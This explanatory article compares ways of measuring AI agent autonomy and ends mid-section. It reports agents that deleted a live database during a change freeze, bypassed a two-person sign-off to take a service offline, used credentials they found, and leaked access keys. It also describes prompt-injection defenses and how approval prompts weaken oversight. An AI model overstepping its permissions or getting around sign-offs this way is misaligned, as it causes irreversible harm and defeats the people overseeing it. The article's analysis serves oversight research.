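# Measuring AI agent autonomy: how often people intervene, or whether actions can be undone

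## What the four measures count, and what they are meant to predict

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. Its autonomy is the degree to which it acts without human direction or review. Developers, regulators and the businesses that deploy agents all want to measure autonomy, largely because they expect more autonomous agents to cause more harm that nobody catches. They disagree about which of four things to measure: how often people step in, how long the agent runs unattended, what it is able to do, or whether people can undo what it has done. These measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, so it matters which of them best predicts that harm.

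### Tool calls and approval prompts

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of system that runs a chatbot. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through one of its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Ordinary software called the harness turns the model's output into real actions and passes the results back.

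A tool call is a single action an agent takes through a tool. A programmer who asks an agent to fix one bug may set off fifty tool calls, such as opening a file, searching for a function, changing a line, running the tests, and reading the error message.

The harness can hold back a tool call until a person approves it. The request for approval is called an approval prompt. Anthropic documents these prompts for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. For example, before the agent runs a project's tests, the user sees a short description of the action, the exact command, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command; yes, and switch to a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews actions in the user's place; or no. If the user adds a comment to a "no", the agent receives it as the reason and keeps working. A "no" without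 a comment ends the agent's turn, which is the stretch of work that the user's last message started.

Clicking "Don't ask again" once approves a whole class of future calls, which then produce no prompt. Users can also write permission rules by hand. Allow rules let a tool run without approval, ask rules force a prompt, and deny rules block the call. The number of prompts in a log therefore depends on the settings as well as on what the agent did.

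### What "human involvement" lumps together

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The figure is an upper bound, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled a call as having human involvement when it had none. A bigger difficulty is that "in some way" covers so much. The intervention rate in *AI Agent Systems* (2026) likewise counts manual approval, correction and rollback together, and Lassiter and Bent repeat that measure in their survey of agent metrics in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Such a number can combine five quite different events.

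When a person approves a prompt, the action goes ahead as it would have without them, so the approval counts as review but not as an intervention. The review may be cursory. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Approval also covers only what the person could see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that somebody who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command. *DelegateEval* (2026) also distinguishes reviewing a document from authorising someone to send it.

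A person can refuse a prompt, which stops the action. The refusal is an intervention in the plainest sense because it is a human act that changes what the agent does.

A person can also intervene by interrupting a run without waiting for a prompt, though many interruptions have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% happened because users had enough help to continue by themselves.

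An intervention count can miss how much of the work a person does after taking over. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with an agent on 400 web tasks. They measured how often each person intervened, how many steps the person took, and whether control went back to the agent. One group of users intervened rarely and late, then tended to keep control and finish the task themselves. Another group rarely intervened because they let the agent finish. Intervention counts alone put these two groups close together, although people in the first group often did the last part of the job.

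Finally, the agent can stop on its own to offer a choice between approaches, ask for a missing password, or get confirmation before it acts. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The person's answer counts as an intervention only if it changes what the agent does.

Some kinds of intervention can be far more common than others. For *Atria Dawn* (2026), the developers of the AI model of that name asked project participants to recall the most consequential difficulty in each of 588 tasks. Human help got 76% of the tasks moving again, mostly by adding context or diagnosing the problem, while people took over the work in 0.7%. So when OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports at least one intervention in over half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the count alone doesn't show whether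 people rescued the task or only gave a hint.

### Oversight failure

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening where risks require it, and they judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. On that view, an approval prompt is useful only to the extent that it prevents harm. Oversight fails when an agent takes a harmful action that the responsible people would have refused, and they do not stop it or repair the harm in time. This can happen even when someone approved the action, because a person who clicks "yes" without reading the prompt has not accepted the harm.

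Sometimes nobody notices the harm. For example, an agent might copy customer records into a public folder that no one at the company ever checks.

People sometimes notice an agent's action too late to stop it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite an example in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 recorded incidents. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of the deletion after it was complete.

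Sometimes people know what happened but cannot repair it, or cannot repair it soon enough. In another case that Wang and colleagues describe, Amazon's agent Kiro bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The outage ended, but a customer who needed the service that day would probably not say it ended "in time".

These forms overlap, since noticing a problem late does little harm if people can still fix it. The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have abilities that roughly match them. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's published text, they must be able to detect and address anomalies, override or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

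### The four measures, and two invented agents

Each measure turns a different part of this picture into a number:

- The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by the number of actions, sessions, hours or miles, and a lower rate suggests more autonomy.
- Unattended time is how long an agent works between two points of human involvement.
- Action space is everything that an agent's tools, permissions and credentials let it do, whether or not it ever does it.
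- Reversibility is the share of an agent's actions whose effects people can undo so that the earlier state returns.

Unattended time differs from the "time horizon" published by the evaluation group METR, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how many hours they take a human. Anthropic notes that the time horizon does not measure how long the model actually runs. For example, an agent that takes ten minutes to do a job that would take a person five hours has a short unattended time despite its long time horizon.

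Some researchers would not count all four as measures of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent operates without its user, and agency as its capacity to act, which depends on its tools. In the paper's example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. The distinction is useful, but it does not establish which property better predicts oversight failure.

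An invented example makes the conflict concrete. A company sets two agents to tidying its cloud storage. Agent A has six tools: it can list, move and rename files, put them in a recycle bin, change who may see them, and send email. Its login covers the whole company's storage. Agent B can only list files and delete them permanently, and its login covers one folder of old projects. Their logs look like this:

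| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, including refused ones | 100 | 400 |
| Working minutes | 60 | 120 |
| Prompts granted | 8 | 0 |
| Prompts refused | 2 | 0 |
| Interruptions | 0 | 4 |
| Takeovers | 0 | 1 |
| Stops the agent made itself | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | 6 | 2 |
| Completed calls with no undo | 2 | 40 |

Agent A stopped once to ask a question, and the answer let it continue as planned, so its only interventions are the two refusals. Agent B has five interventions: four interruptions and one takeover, in which an employee sorted some files by hand before giving control back.

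Every prompt or question counts as human involvement and ends a stretch of unattended time. Agent A's hour contains eleven, which divide it into twelve stretches averaging five minutes. Agent B's two hours contain five, which divide them into six stretches averaging twenty minutes.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | More autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per 100 calls | 2 | 1.25 | B |
| Interventions per hour | 2 | 2.5 | A |
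| Average unattended time | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | B |
| Action space | 6 tools, all storage | 2 tools, one folder | A |
| Share of calls with an undo | 98% | 90% | B |

The intervention rate depends on whether it is measured per call or per hour, and on what counts as an intervention. Agent B makes twice as many calls a minute as Agent A, so its interventions look rare per call but frequent per hour. If the company counted granted prompts as interventions, Agent A's rate would rise from 2 to 10 per 100 calls, even though the agent did nothing differently.

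If the company fears losing files, it should worry more about Agent B, which has already made forty deletions that nobody can undo. Agent A is the greater concern for leaks because it could give outsiders access to the payroll folder in a single call, although the log contains no sign of this.

### From actions to unrepaired harms

A simple piece of accounting connects the measures to the thing they are supposed to predict:

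**unrepaired harms = actions × share that are harmful × share not stopped × share not repaired**

Each share is a fraction of what remains after the previous step. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% are harmful ones that the responsible people would refuse, there are 100 such actions. People fail to stop 20% of those, so 20 get through. They fail to repair 10% of the 20, which leaves two unrepaired harms. A lost draft and a lost database each count as one harm, so accounting for severity requires adding weights.

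The intervention rate can be used to work out the share of harmful actions not stopped only if the number of harmful actions is known. In the run above, people stopped 80 of the 100 harmful actions. If they made no other interventions, the rate was 0.8 per 100 actions. If the agent had taken 400 harmful actions and people had still stopped only 80, the rate would be the same, but 320 harmful actions would have got through instead of 20.

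Unattended time also affects the share not stopped, since it limits how soon a person can react, and it affects how many actions accumulate before anyone looks. Action space affects the harmful share, because an agent can't leak a file it can't open. It also affects severity, which the formula leaves out. Reversibility affects the share not repaired, though people won't undo an action unless they know it needs undoing.

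Estimating each term separately and multiplying can give the wrong answer, because the terms may not be independent. Suppose again that the agent takes 100 harmful actions and people fail to stop 20, and that 10 of the 100 are beyond repair. If people miss irreparable actions at the same rate as the others, two of the ten get through. But irreparable actions may also be quick, like sending an email, and then people could miss all ten. Or people may watch deletions and payments most closely and catch all ten. The separate shares are identical in all three cases, but the number of irreparable actions that get through ranges from zero to ten. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, but that is a share of all calls, and the share among missed harmful actions could be different.

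There is some evidence that the terms move together. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent's setup, and not just its model, largely determined whether people could notice, halt and reverse a failure. One setting can change several terms at once. For example, a manager who turns off approval prompts so an agent can work overnight raises both the number of actions and the share that nobody stops, and by morning it may be too late to repair damage that someone could have undone in the first ten minutes.

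## The case for counting interventions and unattended time

If an autonomous agent is one that works without a person, then we can measure its autonomy by counting how often it needs one. Feng and colleagues take this definition from robotics, where autonomy usually means operating for a long time without a human operator. California regulators used similar reasoning when they required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often control switched to a human driver.

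Unattended time is clearly linked to oversight failure, because nobody is there to stop a harmful action. Measuring autonomy this way also takes little extra work, since many companies already log prompts, interruptions and takeovers. They can count these without guessing what an agent might do with its tools or which of its effects people could undo.

### Neglect time and the number of robots one person can run

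*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by how long its user can ignore it. Olsen and Goodrich wanted robots that make good use of human attention, which they treated as the scarce resource, and had little interest in robots that never need people.

Their definition starts with the robot's current effectiveness, such as how fast it is approaching a target. This effectiveness tends to fall once the user looks away, and the neglect time is how long it stays above the minimum the user finds acceptable. In their example, a very simple robot drives in the compass direction the user sets until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is the time it takes to reach the next obstacle. The same robot has a shorter neglect time where there are more rocks per acre, so the measure depends on both the robot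 and the task.

The other ingredient is interaction effort, roughly the time the user needs to get the robot going again, including time spent thinking. Three formulas follow:

- **attention demand = interaction effort ÷ (interaction effort + neglect time)**
- **free time = 1 − attention demand**
- **fan-out = 1 ÷ attention demand**

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run at once. If an agent works well for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, it takes a tenth of its user's attention, so the user could run ten of them. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, described how to measure fan-out and a robot's activity time, and calculated interaction effort from an equation linking the two. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance to study one person managing a team of robots.

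The counting approach's most direct prediction about oversight failure comes from fan-out. If a company assigns thirty of those agents to the same person, each gets one minute of attention every half hour. Each agent then works well for nine minutes and spends the next twenty stuck or going wrong. In that time the simple robot would sit harmlessly beside its rock, wasting time, but an AI agent that keeps running commands could do a lot of damage.

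The real limit is probably lower than the formula gives. Olsen and Goodrich note that interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the operator has more to remember. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, add that the model assumes the operator moves neatly from one robot to the next and never handles a false alarm.

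Olsen and Goodrich also found neglect time hard to measure. They could put a robot in a random place and time how long it made progress, but real users often saw it heading for a dead end and stepped in before its measured effectiveness dropped. Measuring the time until the user's next instruction matches actual use better, but a user who distrusts the robot steps in sooner, which lowers its measured autonomy even though the robot is the same. They also pointed out that anyone can raise a robot's neglect time by slowing it down. Both problems also arise when measuring the autonomy of AI agents.

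### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues sort agents by how their users are involved. They describe five user roles, from least to most agent autonomy, and illustrate each with the same agent and the same request to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy.

- Operator: the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when asked.
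- Collaborator: the user and the agent agree on a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
- Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants a sign-off on a consequential action.
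- Observer: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

They propose placing an agent on this scale with an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, its user is an observer. If it falls short, the testers offer approvals, then advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed, so a nervous user who interrupts constantly doesn't make the agent look less autonomous. The drawback is that an agent at the lowest level needs five rounds of testing.

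An example from Feng and colleagues shows why their autonomy levels are a weak guide to risk. Suppose one agent can earn money online by itself, while another can do so only after its user clicks "approve". The researchers judge the two agents' risks to be similar, but a safety policy that tests agents working alone would flag only the first.

### What the formulas count

*AI Agent Systems* gives two formulas for a set of N tasks:

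- **intervention rate = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) ÷ N**
- **interventions per step = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) ÷ (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N)**

Here H is the number of interventions in a task and T is the number of steps. The intervention rate is the average of h, which is 1 for a task in which anyone stepped in and 0 otherwise. This rate can diverge sharply from the number of interventions per step. In ten tasks of fifty steps each, twenty interventions come to 0.04 per step. The intervention rate is 10% if all twenty happen in one task, and 100% if two happen in every task.

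Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of agents for chemistry, count only the points where the work cannot continue without a person:

**mandatory human-intervention rate = mandatory gates ÷ consequential decisions**

If an agent makes twelve consequential decisions and has to wait for a chemist at three of them, the rate is 25%. AutoLabs, one system in the survey, corrects its own laboratory protocols, but a person has to verify them before the equipment runs, so that check counts as a gate. Monitoring, emergency stops and later inspection do not count. The rate is a sensible measure of how much an agent depends on people, but it gives an odd result as a guide to oversight failure, because a laboratory where a chemist watches every experiment from beside the stop button and a laboratory with nobody in the building can both score zero.

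Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, offer the most careful version of the idea. They address prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. Their defense labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. Software then checks each tool call against a policy. Calls that comply run automatically, and a person has to approve the rest.

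Two measures are based on how many of an agent's calls need human approval. The "human-in-the-loop load" is the total number of these calls across the tasks the agent completes. "Task completion rate with at most k interventions" is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than k such calls per task.

For example, suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes eight, and those eight contain 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 10 calls that need approval. The load is their sum, 17. The agent completed three of the ten tasks without any approvals, so the completion rate at k = 0 is 30%.

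Now suppose that the task with ten approvals came from an email listing ten things to do. Kolluri and colleagues let their agent ask the user to vouch for the whole email once, after which it can carry out all ten items without asking again. The load falls to 8:

| Most approvals allowed per task (k) | Completed, approving each call | Completed, vouching for the email |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
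| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 80% |
| No limit | 80% | 80% |

In their experiments on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, a basic version of the defense cut the load by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own agent, Prudentia, cut the load by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, an earlier agent with the same kind of defense. On a second set of tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals.

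The load has to be read alongside the completion rate, because an agent that fails every task has a load of zero. The "interventions" here are approval prompts, and the calculation assumes a person would grant them all, so it measures how often the agent asks for approval, not how often a person changes anything. Researchers have run separate experiments on whether people catch the harmful requests in such prompts.

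Still, as Kolluri and colleagues point out, a low number of approval requests can mean different things. Prudentia asks for approval less often because software has already ruled out certain attacks. An agent also asks less often if its user has switched off approval prompts and put nothing in their place. The two could ask equally often but have very different chances of doing harm. Vouching for an email raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. One click replaces ten, but if the email is malicious, that click lets all ten actions through.

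A count also treats a small correction the same as a change of direction. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a long research program where an agent designed and tested neural networks. People moved the project from one phase to the next, repaired failures and added tools. The agent chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results. But in one intervention the researchers asked for bolder ideas and supplied five examples, and the agent then tested adaptations of all five. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* measures the size of interventions by dividing human steps by agent steps, but that wouldn't help much here because writing five suggestions takes very few steps.

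### Anthropic's field study

Anthropic's February 2026 study examines these counts in ordinary use, with data from two sources. The sample of about a million tool calls came from thousands of customers of the company's public API, which businesses use to build their own agents on its models. Anthropic could examine those calls only one at a time, because it has no reliable way to join them into sessions. Claude Code supplied complete sessions, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software work.

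The best evidence for counting interventions comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That probably would not have happened if people had merely stopped paying attention, so interventions seem to have fallen because the agent needed less help.

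That is weaker evidence about harm. The intervention figure averages sessions of all kinds, while the success figure covers only the hardest tasks. Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded. A session can also succeed at its task and leave a security hole that nobody finds for months.

Among Claude Code users in general, more experienced users appear to give the agent more autonomy if one counts approval prompts, but less if one counts interruptions. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

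Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though Anthropic mentions other possibilities. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start.

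If Anthropic is right, a higher interruption rate can be a sign of better oversight. That makes the rate hard to use as a warning, because it rises both when an agent makes more mistakes and when its user catches more of them.

On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

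The agent's own stops partly made up for this in Claude Code. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and these questions increased faster than interruptions. Of the stops in a sample of 500,000 turns, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, and only 11% to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so the number of stops doesn't show how many mistakes they prevented.

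Anthropic also had Claude rate groups of similar API calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be operating. Routine checks of a system's health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Code that secretly leaked access keys, one of the highest-risk groups, averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, though Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests. These extreme examples show that an agent can work very independently on something harmless, but they don't establish how closely the two scores track each other overall.

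The study's finding that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible needs similar care. Claude judged each action from the context of a single tool call, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They could not tell real actions from simulated ones, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that edits files 500 times and then emails the wrong customer contributes 500 reversible actions and one irreversible one.

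The data cover one company's models over a few months and don't record which sessions ended in harm, so the study can't establish whether intervention counts predict oversight failure. Anthropic itself advises policymakers not to require approval of every action, and to ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and step in.

### Unattended time

Unattended time is closely related to the intervention rate. If people intervene four times an hour and otherwise leave the agent alone, the average unattended stretch is about fifteen minutes. The two measures give different results when people grant permission or answer questions, because these responses end an unattended stretch but aren't necessarily interventions.

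The average length of an unattended stretch can hide the long stretches that matter most. Suppose two agents each work for four hours and a supervisor checks each one four times. The supervisor spaces the first agent's checks evenly, so each of the five stretches lasts 48 minutes, and a mistake made at a random moment waits 24 minutes on average before anyone looks. The supervisor checks the second agent every two and a half minutes for the first ten minutes and then goes to a meeting, so the last stretch lasts 230 minutes. The average stretch is still 48 minutes, but a random mistake waits about 110 minutes on average, because most mistakes fall into the long stretch.

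This is a good reason to look at the longest runs, as Anthropic did when it measured "turn duration", the time from when Claude Code starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stayed close to 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also focuses on the top percentile, and treats a turn as a series of agent actions between two human inputs.

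Turn duration can overstate unattended time. Granting approval at a prompt doesn't end a Claude Code turn, so a long turn may include several moments when a person was looking. Turn duration also differs from neglect time, which Olsen and Goodrich stop counting when the robot's work becomes unacceptable. A turn continues until the agent stops or someone stops it, so an agent that goes wrong after two minutes and carries on for forty has a long turn and a short neglect time.

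Several other things can change the number of minutes without changing how much the agent does alone:

- Faster models shorten turns. Anthropic sells a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If generating output took up all of a 25-minute turn, the same work would now take ten minutes, and the agent would appear less autonomous. This is the slow-robot problem in reverse.
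- Subagents, which are helper agents that work on parts of a task at the same time, also shorten turns. Six of them working for ten minutes do an hour's worth of agent work, and they may take six times as many actions before anyone looks.
- Product defaults decide how often the agent has to ask. A company that ships the same model with automatic approval switched on would record longer unattended stretches from the first day.

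Changes in the mix of users can also change the figures. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, while the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this was partly because of the new users and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Before that, the longest turns had grown steadily longer, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed as well as better models.

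Counting the actions in each unattended stretch, including those of subagents, would remove most of the distortion from speed and parallel work. Unlike a count of minutes, it would also measure how many chances to do harm the agent had before anyone looked. Product defaults would still affect the count, but that may be acceptable, because when a default lets an agent take 300 actions without review, those actions do go unreviewed.

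### Why METR's time horizon is a different measure

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can complete, though people often cite it as a measure of how long agents can work alone. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

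Anthropic's study compared METR's estimate of a nearly five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic took the gap as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, though it warned that the figures aren't directly comparable. This weakens the conclusion considerably, because a model that does five hours of human work in half an hour never needs a 42-minute turn, however much its user trusts it. METR's tests also involve no human help and no real-world consequences, so they can't measure how often a person would have needed to step in.

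The hours are less exact than they look. METR estimates a task's length from how long it took the people who completed it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a consistent error in the task times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

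The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

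Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter as well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates, derived from models' general benchmark scores, with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those observed at Google.

The time horizon still matters for oversight because it affects how much work an agent can finish between checks. If an agent takes one hour to complete a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, its unattended time is one hour, but its supervisor has more than three working days' worth of work to review.

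## The case for measuring what an agent is able to do

Intervention counts and unattended time can only be measured from a record of the agent at work. A company deciding whether to connect an agent to its payment system has no such record, but it can list the tools, permissions and credentials the agent would have. If none of them gives the agent a way to move money, it can't pay a forged invoice, no matter how badly the model behaves or how little staff supervise it.

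Stein (2026) similarly argues in *How are AI agents used?* that the model determines how prone an agent is to misaligned behavior, while the tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful action. Agents that deleted live databases could do so because they had tools for changing databases. But tools limit only what the agent does itself. An agent that cannot act at all can still mislead its user into acting.

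Stein does not call this autonomy. In that study, autonomy depends on how developers configure the agent. An earlier method that Stein helped design combines the two.

### Scoring autonomy from code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score an agent by reading the code of its harness, which they call orchestration code. This costs less than testing a running agent, and the agent can't do any damage in the process. They rate two attributes that affect the agent's impact (its actions and its environment) and three that affect oversight:

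| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the computer it runs on | Full access to the internet and the computer it runs on |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | Flexible, with no limit |
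| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

The method was tried on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, where each attribute corresponds to particular settings. For example, the setting "human_input_mode" can be "always", "terminate" or "never", which give the three levels of human involvement. For actions, the rater checks whether the developer has switched off code execution. If it is still on, the application gets the highest level for actions.

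Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications. Eight could run arbitrary code, seven had an unconstrained environment, and seven never had to consult a person. All ten kept logs or offered something better. The scores form a profile with no total, so they can't be used to rank two agents by autonomy when one can do more and the other consults people less often.

The researchers also measured how much the raters agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Overall agreement was 0.64, but agreement on actions was only 0.30, the lowest of the five. This makes it harder to rely on code to determine what actions an agent can take. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so the AutoGen settings don't show everything an agent can do. A container can also look more restrictive than it is if the agent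 can still reach other systems through their programming interfaces.

The oversight settings can also be misleading. GraphRAG-Ollama, one of the ten applications, received the lowest autonomy level for human involvement. One of its subagents consults the user, but the subagents that carry out the work run without human involvement.

Most developers kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, though one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a container. Whoever writes a framework's defaults therefore has some control over many agents that others build.

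### What tools agents are given

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers publish MCP "servers", each offering one or more tools. In a random sample of 195 servers, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found a median of 8 tools per server and a maximum of 300.

Stein collected 177,436 MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and used a language model to sort them into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, an inbox or a drone's course. Action tools made up 36% of the tools published, and their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period.

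Downloads are a rough guide to use, because Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures, and a download may just be a developer installing a server to try it out. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files. Finance was an exception, and the number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Tools don't come with reliable labels. MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but the marks are optional and nobody enforces them. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, checked 98,291 tools and found that 26% had no marks at all. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and marked every one, and among the rest, 47% had no marks. Developers had marked only 3.1% of all the tools as destructive, which is not a reliable estimate of how many are.

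Reading the code instead is difficult. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, wrote a program to search 1,000 code repositories for tools that could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. When they listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. Language models did better at judging tools that had already been found. Their labels matched human annotators' labels for 51 of the 56 tools the annotators were sure about.

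### Why counting tools misleads

Even if an inspector finds every tool, the number of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can do, because a single command line, or shell, lets the agent run any program its permissions allow. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classified only 5.0% of the MCP tools it examined as running terminal commands, but one such tool can perform the functions of many others.

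Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested this on 174 tasks in a simulated software company. They gave the same model either a catalog of 60 specialized tools or only a shell. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.9% with the catalog, 69.4% with the shell and 67.2% with both, so adding the 60 tools to the shell brought no detectable improvement. In another version, the agent could write tools and save them for later tasks. It wrote 21, which also brought no detectable improvement. These tools couldn't have enlarged its action space because the shell could already run any code they contained.

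These scores measure useful work, and an agent that does more useful work isn't necessarily able to do more harm. A shell can be expected to allow more harm because it can run arbitrary code, while the catalog contains only functions the company has approved. Mak and colleagues therefore recommend the shell only where a company can isolate whatever the agent runs.

The shell also distorts counts of actions. The median shell call in the experiment contained four commands, and more than a quarter of the calls contained loops or other control structures. One call could therefore do what would otherwise take many, so intervention rates per call are hard to compare between agents.

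Sorting the tools by kind helps only a little, because one tool can belong to several categories. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) gives the example of SQL, a language for working with databases. A tool that runs SQL can read data, do calculations, or change records, depending on the query.

A tool's reach also depends on credentials. Stein notes that an agent with a general browser or the ability to run code can get into a user's Google Drive if it has the right login or access token, even without a dedicated Google Drive tool. The inspector may not know about all of these credentials in advance. Suppose an agent has a shell and a password for a test database. During the task, it finds the password for the live database in a settings file. It has the same tools as before, but it can now delete customer records. Agents have used credentials they found this way in real incidents.

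A careful inspector would therefore have to search everything the agent can read, then search whatever any passwords or tokens found there open, and repeat until nothing new turned up. For an agent with access to a whole company's files, that could be a very large job.

### Empowerment

A better measure would depend on what an agent can bring about, however its tools are packaged. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe such a measure, called empowerment. They proposed it as a general drive that might guide animals and robots toward situations where they have more options. Informally, it is the most information an agent could send through its environment from its actions to its own later observations:

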